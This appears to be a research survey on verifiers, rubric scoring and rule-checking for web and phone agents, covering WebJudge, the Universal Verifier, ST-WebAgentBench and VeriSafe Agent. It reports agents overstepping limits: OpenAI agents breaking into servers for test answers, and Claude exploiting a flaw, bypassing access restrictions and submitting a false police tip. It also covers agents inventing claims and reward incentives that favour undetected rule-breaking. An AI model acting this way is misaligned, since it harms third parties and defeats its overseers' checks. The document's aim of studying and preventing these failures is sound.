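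## Rubric verifiers: when process and outcome scores disagree

A run can fail even though every step was correct, for example if the only kettle under £40 sells out while the agent is at the checkout. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, therefore give each finished run two scores. One is the share of points it earns on a rubric, a list of requirements drawn from the instruction. The other is a yes-or-no score for whether the user got what they asked for. WebJudge, an earlier judge, also extracts requirements from the instruction but gives only the yes-or-no score.

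### WebJudge's key points

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, introduced WebJudge along with Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. WebJudge works in three stages:

1. A language model reads the instruction and lists its key points. For the kettle, these would be a price under £40, no sign-up and a completed order.
2. The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. It keeps the screenshots that reach a set threshold.
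3. The model reads the instruction, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, then decides whether the run succeeded.

Giving the judge selected screenshots is a compromise between giving it only the last screen, which may not show a price filter the agent set earlier, and giving it all 100 screens of a long run, which is too much to process.

At least two people labelled each run by six agents. With OpenAI's o4-mini as its model, WebJudge agreed with their labels on 85.7% of runs, compared with 78.7% for the judge from the WebVoyager benchmark. A small model trained to select the screenshots raised WebJudge's agreement to 87.0%. These figures are well above the 61% a judge would get by rejecting every run, since people passed about 39% of them. The o4-mini version was slightly too strict, passing fewer of each agent's runs than people did.

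WebJudge ignores the agent's final answer because agents often invent details there that could mislead a judge. It therefore can't detect when an agent finds the right information but reports it wrongly.

Later judges improve on different parts of this method. SeekJudge adds follow-up questions about single screenshots. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives its verifier tools such as a command line and Python, so it can check things the screenshots don't show. Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier still relies on the record of the run, but it reads the final answer and selects screenshots separately for each requirement.

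### The rubric score and the outcome verdict

Each criterion in a rubric carries a number of points. The process score is

rubric score = points earned ÷ points available, counting only the criteria that apply

In one task, the user wants the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi, or to be told if there are no flights. The rubric gives 2 points for running the search, 7 for finding out whether direct flights exist and 4 for reporting the seat price. The last criterion is conditional and counts only if there are direct flights. In the published run there were, and the agent earned 2, 7 and 1 points, or 10 out of 13 (0.77). If there had been none, the last criterion would have been left out of both the points earned and the points possible, and the agent would have scored 9 out of 9 with the same scores on the first two.

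Rosset and colleagues count a score of 0.8 or more as a good process, so the AirAsia run falls just short. To score the outcome, the verifier judges whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Such a user would forgive an agent for rounding $5.95 to $6, but not for inventing a fact or buying an unwanted warranty.

### Writing and checking a rubric

A language model writes the rubric from the instruction alone, before it receives the agent's run. In early versions, a single request produced both the rubric and the scores, and the model tended to write criteria that matched what the agent had done.

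Models also add requirements that the user never stated. In one task, the agent had to find a concert on Eventbrite and then songs by the performers on Spotify. An early rubric also required the ticket price, a link to the event and links to the songs, and the agent scored 5 out of 9. Without those three criteria it scored 5 out of 6, which turned a failure into a pass. Web-Shepherd similarly invents some checklist items.

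Rosset and colleagues also try to avoid deducting points more than once for the same mistake. In one task, a user asked for the net worth of whichever member of two boy bands had the longest surname. The agent lost points for choosing Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, but it could still earn the points for finding the net worth of the person it had chosen. This scoring shows more precisely where the agent went wrong, but it also lets a run earn most of its points and still give the user a wrong answer, so the separate outcome verdict is essential.

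To score a run, the verifier rates every screenshot against every criterion and keeps the most relevant ones for each. It fills in the rubric once from the agent's text and actions, then again with the screenshots. Differences between the two can expose invented claims. For example, one agent reported that an AI model had improved a test score by 6.2%, although the page it had read gave 2.8%. The verifier then checks for side effects the user didn't ask for, and finally judges the outcome. In a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, scoring took 65 calls to a language model.

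### Agreement with human labels

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on CUAVerifierBench, a set of 246 runs by Fara-7B, a small agent from Microsoft. In-house experts labelled 140 of them. Annotators managed by Browserbase, a company that provides browsers for AI agents, labelled the other 106, which come from Online-Mind2Web. The table compares outcome verdicts with the human labels. WebJudge uses o4-mini and the Universal Verifier uses GPT-5.2.

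| Runs | Verifier | Agreement | Kappa | Failed runs approved | Successful runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | WebJudge | 72% | 0.44 | 22% | 33% |
| In-house | Universal Verifier | 81% | 0.64 | 1% | 32% |
| Browserbase | WebJudge | 64% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| Browserbase | Universal Verifier | 88% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

WebJudge still trailed when it also used GPT-5.2, with a kappa of 0.33 on the in-house runs and 0.31 on the others, so the newer model doesn't explain the lead.

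The in-house result is probably too favourable, because Rosset developed the verifier over 32 experiments while measuring agreement on those same runs. The Browserbase runs are a better test, but the annotators gave the labels in the table after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdicts and reasons. Against their earlier labels, its kappa was only 0.39, and it rejected 62% of the runs they had passed. The published error rates imply that the annotators counted about 30 successes at first and about 17 afterwards.

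Many of those changes were probably right. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set all the correct filters, and an annotator initially trusted the result, but the verifier flagged a cheaper car in the same list. However, Rosset and colleagues didn't test whether annotators would also have accepted a wrong verdict that came with a plausible explanation.

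This affects the main claim, that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. Before the annotators saw the verifier's verdicts, the claim held for process, where the verifier's kappa with the annotators was 0.43 and the annotators' kappa with each other was between 0.36 and 0.45, depending on the measure. It did not hold for outcomes, where the verifier's kappa was 0.39 and the annotators' was 0.57.

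By the labels in the table, more than a third of the runs the verifier approved had actually failed, compared with about seven in ten for WebJudge. The verifier's share is this high, despite an error rate of only 8% on failed runs, because only about one in six of the Browserbase runs succeeded. Browserbase, however, announced that the verifier had cut false positives to essentially zero and was accurate enough to use as a training reward. It also argues that every false positive teaches an agent to look successful rather than to succeed.

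### Four combinations of process and outcome

Suppose the rubric for the kettle task gives 4 points for checking the price against the limit, 2 for putting a suitable kettle in the basket, and 4 for ordering as a guest. The last criterion applies only if a suitable kettle is in stock.

| | The user gets a suitable kettle | The user does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Good process** | The agent filters to under £40, adds a £32 kettle and orders it as a guest. **10/10, yes** | The agent does the same, but the last kettle sells out before payment, and the agent reports this. **6/6, no** |
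| **Poor process** | The agent adds the first kettle without looking at the price, which happens to be £32, and orders it as a guest. **6/10, yes** | The agent adds the first kettle without looking at the price, which is £45, and orders it as a guest. **4/10, no** |

Within each row, the agent behaves in much the same way, and the outcome depends on the shop. The process score is useful because it depends less on factors outside the agent's control.

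Runs often have a good process but a failed outcome. The error rates for the in-house runs imply that people judged the process good in 106 of the 140 and the outcome successful in 81, so at least 25 runs had a good process but a failed outcome. The Universal Verifier also scored GPT-5's runs on WebTailBench, another set of web tasks, and rated the process good in 63.5% and the outcome successful in 39.9%. Blocked sites and sold-out items explain only some of these cases. An agent can also lose a fifth of the points through its own mistakes and still count as having a good process, because the threshold is 0.8.

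*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* has a table of 11 scenarios, and the process and outcome scores clearly conflict in only one, when the site or shop blocks the agent. An agent that gets around the obstacle and delivers a correct result succeeds on both scores, even if it used a different source. An agent that invents facts or buys extra items fails on both. This is because the process score is meant to excuse failures beyond the agent's control, not to mark down successes that took an unusual route.

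Under these definitions, a run can succeed despite a poor process. In the table, an avoidable mistake makes the outcome a failure only if it affects the goal. Elsewhere, the paper lists ignoring an available filter as a mistake that should lower the process score. The lucky £32 purchase should therefore lose process points but still count as a success. Rosset and colleagues don't report how often such runs occur.

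Rosset and colleagues also had an AI agent refine the verifier, and one of the agent's changes made the process and outcome scores less independent. If a run earned at least 95% of its rubric points, the verifier had to name a specific critical problem before it could mark the outcome as failed. They call this the most effective single change, but kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 when they repeated tests with identical prompts, so the improvement may have been chance.

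### Detours and forbidden routes

OSWorld-Pro (Wang et al.) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but got stuck several times. It once spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the task, although it averaged 7.2 steps per completed subgoal. An outcome score would give this run full marks, and so could a rubric without a criterion for wasted steps. Labels for individual steps would show the problem.

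Step scores and outcomes tend to agree overall. In Chae and colleagues' plot, Web-Shepherd's scores rose in successful runs and stayed fairly flat in failed ones. But such a trend can hide individual conflicts. In the sold-out run, the agent completes most of the checklist, so its score would climb much like a successful run's. A 59-step detour would appear as a flat stretch in a run that later succeeds, and the plot would blur it because Chae and colleagues rescaled all runs to the same length.

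Some detours are also useful. Xue and colleagues found that OpenAI's Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed, partly because it explored sites and rechecked its work. It was the most successful of the six agents, with a success rate of 61.3%. Other agents committed to one route and took about as many steps as a person, but often got stuck at dead ends.

Breaking rules to complete a task is much more serious than taking unnecessary steps. Wang and colleagues cite a security incident at OpenAI in which agents broke into other organisations' servers to get the answers to a test. If the answers were correct, a check of the result alone would have rewarded the break-in.

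### Which score training should follow

Rosset and colleagues did not train an agent on either the process or the outcome score, so the effects on training are predictions. When the scores agree, there is little to decide about the reward. A good run that succeeds should earn the most, and for a poor run that fails, the rubric helps identify which parts went wrong.

If the obstacle was beyond the agent's control, training should follow the process score. Suppose an agent is asked to buy a kettle for under £40, but all of those are sold out. In two of its four attempts it reports this, and in the other two it buys a £45 kettle without checking the price. All four attempts fail, so under GRPO every outcome advantage is zero. The ordering criterion doesn't apply, so the honest reports score 6/6 and the purchases 0/6, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. The agent learns to report the problem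 instead of buying the wrong kettle.

But rewarding process alone could teach the agent to give up too easily. Under Rosset and colleagues' rules, an agent that reports an obstacle without trying an alternative gets full process credit. Finding a suitable kettle in another shop can't raise that score, and an attempt that goes wrong may lower it. So reporting the obstacle always scores at least as well as trying to solve the problem, even though it leaves the user with nothing.

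Adding the outcome to the reward restores the incentive to try another shop. If the reward is the rubric score plus 1 for a successful outcome, reporting the obstacle earns 1, while trying another shop earns 2 if it works and, say, 0.6 if it doesn't. The attempt is then worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 29%. If the verifier gave full process credit for a reasonable attempt that failed, any chance of success would be enough. But the agent shouldn't always try, because the user may have wanted the original shop. Rosset and colleagues list silently switching to another source as an error.

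An agent rewarded for effort might also learn to exaggerate obstacles. The Universal Verifier counters this by comparing the agent's claims with the screenshots and by treating giving up after a single failed attempt as the agent's own fault. But deciding whether an agent tried hard enough is a process judgement, and people agreed less on those than on outcomes. A verifier could also wrongly penalise an honest report of an obstacle, since the judges tested on OSWorld-Pro missed most infeasible subgoals.

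Rewarding every step would be worse, because it would favour the agents that persist longest with infeasible subgoals. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 averaged 9.5 steps on each infeasible subgoal it attempted, while Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 39.8.

When a poor process leads to success, the right reward depends on what was poor about it:

- **Luck.** The outcome reward corrects this eventually if the agent's luck varies. An agent that never checks prices will sometimes buy a £45 kettle and get no reward. But if the practice shop always lists a cheap kettle first, only the process score can teach the agent to check.
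- **An unexpected but valid route.** Training should follow the outcome, because the fault lies in the rubric.
- **A detour.** A small penalty is enough, since a large one could discourage useful exploration and checking.
- **A forbidden route.** The run should earn no reward for its result.

One way to combine the scores is to add half the rubric score to the outcome. Of the four kettle runs, the clean purchase would then score 1.5, the lucky one 1.3, the honest report 0.5 and the £45 kettle 0.2. Every success outranks every failure, as in *Tev*, and the rubric ranks the runs within each group. The agent still gains by looking for a solution, and it gets some credit for an honest report when there isn't one. But this formula would give at least 1 to an agent that bought the right kettle by breaking a rule. To prevent that, training needs a separate check that can cancel the reward.

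## ST-WebAgentBench and VeriSafe Agent: checking user limits and safety conditions

A check that can cancel an agent's reward has to know which rules apply, and the instruction contains only some of them. In the kettle task, the conditions come from three places:

- **Limits in the request.** The price must be under £40, and the agent must check out as a guest.
- **Standing rules.** The user or an employer may require the agent to ask before paying, whatever the task is.
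- **Side effects nobody mentioned.** The agent might leave a box ticked that subscribes the user to a newsletter.

A language model can find the user's limits by reading the instruction, and a developer can write the standing rules in advance. Nobody can list every possible side effect, so a checker has to recognise side effects when they happen.

### Why averages handle prohibitions badly

Web-Shepherd's score is an average over checklist items. Suppose a checklist has four actions (search, filter, fill the basket, order) and one rule, "do not create an account". An agent that completes all four actions but creates an account scores 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. An agent that creates no account but stops just before ordering also scores 0.8. If these two runs make up a GRPO group, both get an advantage of zero, and training doesn't favour either.

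Giving the prohibition more weight separates the two runs but also gives more credit to an agent that does nothing. If the prohibition counts as much as the other four items together, an agent that never leaves the home page scores 0.5 because it hasn't created an account, the same score as the agent that created one.

A prohibition is satisfied before the agent does anything, so it adds the same amount to the score at every step until it is broken and doesn't measure progress. The score should drop if the agent breaks it, for example by creating an account when told not to. But Web-Shepherd keeps completed checklist items marked Yes, so a similar critic could mark the prohibition complete at the first step and miss a later violation.

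Rewarding changes in the score doesn't fully solve this. The agent would lose 0.2 for creating the account, but if the account lets it place an order it couldn't place as a guest, it regains the 0.2 by placing the order.

### Gates, penalties and checks before the action

A gate sets the reward to zero if the agent breaks any rule. A separate penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each broken rule. The table shows both for the kettle example, with a penalty of 1.5 per broken rule. In the last two columns, the task score is the average score for the four things to do.

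| Run | Average of five items | Gate | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders as a guest | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Stops before ordering, no account | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Creates an account and orders | 0.8 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Does nothing | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The gate correctly ranks the two runs that tied at 0.8, but it scores breaking a rule no lower than doing nothing. This matters when the agent can't finish the task within the rules. Suppose the shop has no guest checkout and only completed orders earn a reward. An agent that stops and reports this gets 0, while one that creates an account gets 0 if the checker detects it and 1 if it doesn't. Breaking the rule therefore earns a higher average reward than stopping whenever the checker sometimes misses violations.

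A large enough penalty removes that incentive. If the checker misses 30% of violations and the penalty is 1.5, creating an account earns an average reward of 1 − 0.7 × 1.5 = −0.05, slightly less than stopping. With a penalty below about 1.43, the agent would still do better by breaking the rule. But if the penalty is very large and the checker raises false alarms, the agent may learn to avoid useful actions too.

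False alarms also add up under a gate. If each of a task's eight rules has a 2% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, about 15% of faultless runs would lose their reward. A gate on the whole run also lowers the advantage of the search and the price filter, which were correct. If the checker can identify the click that created the account, a developer can penalize only that click.

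Gates and penalties apply after the agent has acted, so they can't protect a user from its first mistake. Checking each action beforehand can prevent that mistake, but this requires determining what the action will do.

### ST-WebAgentBench: completion that counts only if the agent keeps the rules

*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) uses a gate to evaluate agents on business software. Its 375 tasks are in GitLab, SuiteCRM (a system for managing customer records) and the administration pages of an online shop. The tasks have 3,057 "policies", about eight each. These are rules for the agent to follow, unrelated to the policy in reinforcement learning.

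ST-WebAgentBench's rules fall into six groups. Five require the agent to ask before irreversible actions, stay within permitted areas, avoid inventing data, resist hidden instructions on a page while protecting sensitive information, and report errors openly. The sixth sets priorities for when instructions conflict, with the organisation's rules first, then the user's preferences, then the task. For example, if company rules require private GitLab repositories, the agent must keep a new one private even if the user asks for a public one.

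Programs check most of this by looking at the pages the agent visits, the values it enters and the messages it sends. To test consent, they check whether the agent sent a suitable request before acting. A simulated user then approves automatically, so the test doesn't show whether an agent would accept a refusal.

The main measure is completion under policy:

completion under policy = tasks completed with no violations ÷ all tasks

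In a 2026 revision of the ST-WebAgentBench paper, Levy and colleagues tested three agents, all running on GPT-4o. The agents received the active rules with every observation.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Completed with no violations |
|---|---|---|
| AgentWorkflowMemory | about 34% | 20% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26% | 15% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% |
| Average | 24.3% | 15.0% |

On average, about 38% of completed tasks involved at least one violation. AgentWorkflowMemory completed the most tasks but failed to ask for consent 37 times, compared with four for WorkArena-Legacy. WebVoyager had the smallest share of completions with violations, but Levy and colleagues say this is because it rarely got far enough for the rules to apply.

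These figures count a task as completed if any of three attempts succeeded. When an agent had to succeed and follow every rule in all three attempts, the rates fell to 2–5%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about how often newer agents break rules.

Completion under policy also fell from 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on tasks with five or more. Levy and colleagues suggest that agents lack robust ways of handling several constraints, but more rules also mean more chances to break one, even if the agent handles each equally well. The completion rate hardly depended on the number of rules. If it was about 24% throughout, agents kept a single rule in about three quarters of completed tasks. With five independent rules of the same difficulty, they would keep all five in about 24% of completed tasks, or just under 6% of all tasks. The observed 7.1% is slightly higher,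 so the decline doesn't show that agents get worse at following each rule when there are more of them.

### VeriSafe Agent: turning the instruction into logic

VeriSafe Agent checks phone actions before they take effect. Lee, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification*, use GPT-4o to translate the instruction into logical rules, then check those rules with an ordinary program. For the kettle, the rules might be:

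item (type = kettle, price < 40) AND checkout (account = guest) → place order

place order AND result (success = true) → done

Two checks catch translation errors. A program first confirms that the rules are well formed, for example that no rule compares a name with a number. One language model then translates the rules back into ordinary language, and another compares the result with the original instruction.

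The app's developer has to define the items in these rules, such as the price and the type of checkout, and specify which buttons change them. When the agent taps a button, code added to the app intercepts the tap and reports the expected change before the app responds. Unlike GUI-Critic-R1, the checker therefore doesn't have to guess the next screen from a screenshot.

The rules also avoid one problem with checklists because a condition counts as false until the checker has observed its value. For example, "Account = guest" starts as unmet, so the order can't go through until the agent has selected guest checkout.

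In VeriSafe Agent, an ordinary action that makes a condition false triggers a warning, which the agent can override by repeating the action. This override is necessary because an agent buying three apples may have to pass through quantities of one and two. The checker blocks any action the agent marks as critical, such as placing the order, until every condition holds.

One weak point is that the agent itself decides which actions are critical. If it taps "Continue" without realising that this creates an account, it won't mark the tap as critical, so it gets at most a warning, which it can override. The rule format adds to the problem. Every rule lists what must be true before the agent reaches a goal, so the format can't directly express "never do this".

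### How accurate the logical checks are

Lee and colleagues tested the checker on 300 instructions in 18 apps. Half of the instructions matched the recorded actions. The researchers changed a detail in each of the others so that it no longer matched, for example by replacing "top-selling books" with "newly released books".

The checker was right on 94.3% of the instructions when it wrote its rules from scratch. It reached 98.33% when it already had a stored list of conditions suited to the instruction, which is an optimistic assumption for a new request. Its error rates with the stored list correspond to four false alarms and one missed mismatch. On the 25 hardest correct runs, which averaged 19 steps, a GPT-4o critic that reviewed each action in advance wrongly raised an alarm 60% of the time.

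Lee and colleagues then used the checker to guide a phone agent on those 25 hard tasks. The agent completed 10 alone, 19 with rules written from scratch and 23 with stored conditions. GPT-4o critics that reviewed actions before or after execution didn't help it complete any of the 15 tasks it had failed alone. However, VeriSafe Agent also shows the agent which conditions are still unmet, so some of the gain comes from better guidance. In one task, the agent kept switching an upvote on and off until this guidance showed what it had already done.

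The high accuracy applies mainly to limits and goals in the request. Changing "top-selling" to "newly released" tests whether the agent did what the user asked, but not whether it got approval before paying or subscribed the user to a newsletter. The format could express a standing rule about consent if the app recorded the user's approval, but an unmentioned side effect wouldn't break any rule.

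The method also depends on app developers to add code for each state, which Lee and colleagues estimate at five to ten lines. They didn't have the source code of the commercial apps in their test, so they annotated the screens by hand. An agent on an unfamiliar shop's website would have neither the code nor the annotations. A single wrong condition can also block a task completely, whereas an agent can often recover from a language model's bad advice. Lee and colleagues accept that risk to prevent harmful actions.

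### Side effects nobody mentioned

Human reviewers can recognise a side effect even when no rule forbids it. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), experts labelled more than 1,300 web runs for success, unintended side effects and unnecessary repetition. Success and side effects have separate labels, so a run can count as successful even if the agent changed something it shouldn't have.

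The two-score verifier from Rosset and colleagues is stricter. In one task, a user wanted to compare delivery times for a car part at two shops, and the agent added the part to a basket. Side effects like this almost always make the outcome a failure, but they lower the process score only in proportion to their seriousness.

The verifier also has a built-in rule that gives an agent full credit for both process and outcome if it stops before a payment because it lacks permission. If the user had already given permission, stopping there counts as a failure on both. Without this penalty, an agent could avoid every violation by always stopping at the checkout.

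Rosset and colleagues ran the verifier on almost 3,000 runs by two agents. The published rates imply that it found about 24 side effects, fewer than one per 100 runs. Invented or contradicted claims were far more common, at 40 to 108 per 100 runs. The side-effect count includes only what the verifier noticed, so the true number could be higher. It also isn't comparable with the violation rates in ST-WebAgentBench, because that benchmark's designers chose rules that the tasks would test.

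### Agents that work around restrictions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives examples from real websites, including some run by US government agencies. The company groups them into four kinds:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
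- It used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching pages.

Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases it has found as minimal.

*Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR, reports that in most cases of unintended behaviour during evaluations, Claude couldn't finish the task as given and worked around the limit instead of stopping. Anthropic calls this persistence. An agent rewarded only for completing tasks has no reason to stop when it can't finish one as given.

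Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, and the model submitted a made-up sighting through a police tip form about an unsolved homicide. According to the company's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". A checker limited to those prohibitions could have missed the false tip unless it recognised the submission as destructive.

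Anthropic thinks that clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. According to the PyTorchKR summary, it also relies on alignment training and classifiers because users give agents ambiguous tasks every day. The company has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its security and monitoring measures work.

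### The missing training experiment

The studies that introduced these checks did not use them as step rewards. Levy and colleagues used ST-WebAgentBench only for evaluation, and VeriSafe Agent guides an agent without changing its model. GUI-Shepherd, PRO-CUA, ADMIRE, StainFlow and SeekJudge supplied rewards for training, but none has a separate step score for following a rule.

Shang and colleagues' adaptive groups come closest, since harmful actions score 0. But a harmless click that fails also scores 0, so the reward doesn't distinguish breaking a rule from missing a button. Their OSWorld tests measured task success but didn't separately measure how often agents broke rules.

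ST-WebAgentBench would suit a direct comparison of two training methods because its programs can trace violations to particular actions. Researchers could train one agent with a gate on the whole run and another with a penalty on the step that broke the rule, then test both in an application neither agent had trained on. They would need to report completion and violations separately, since an agent that learned to do nothing would break few rules.
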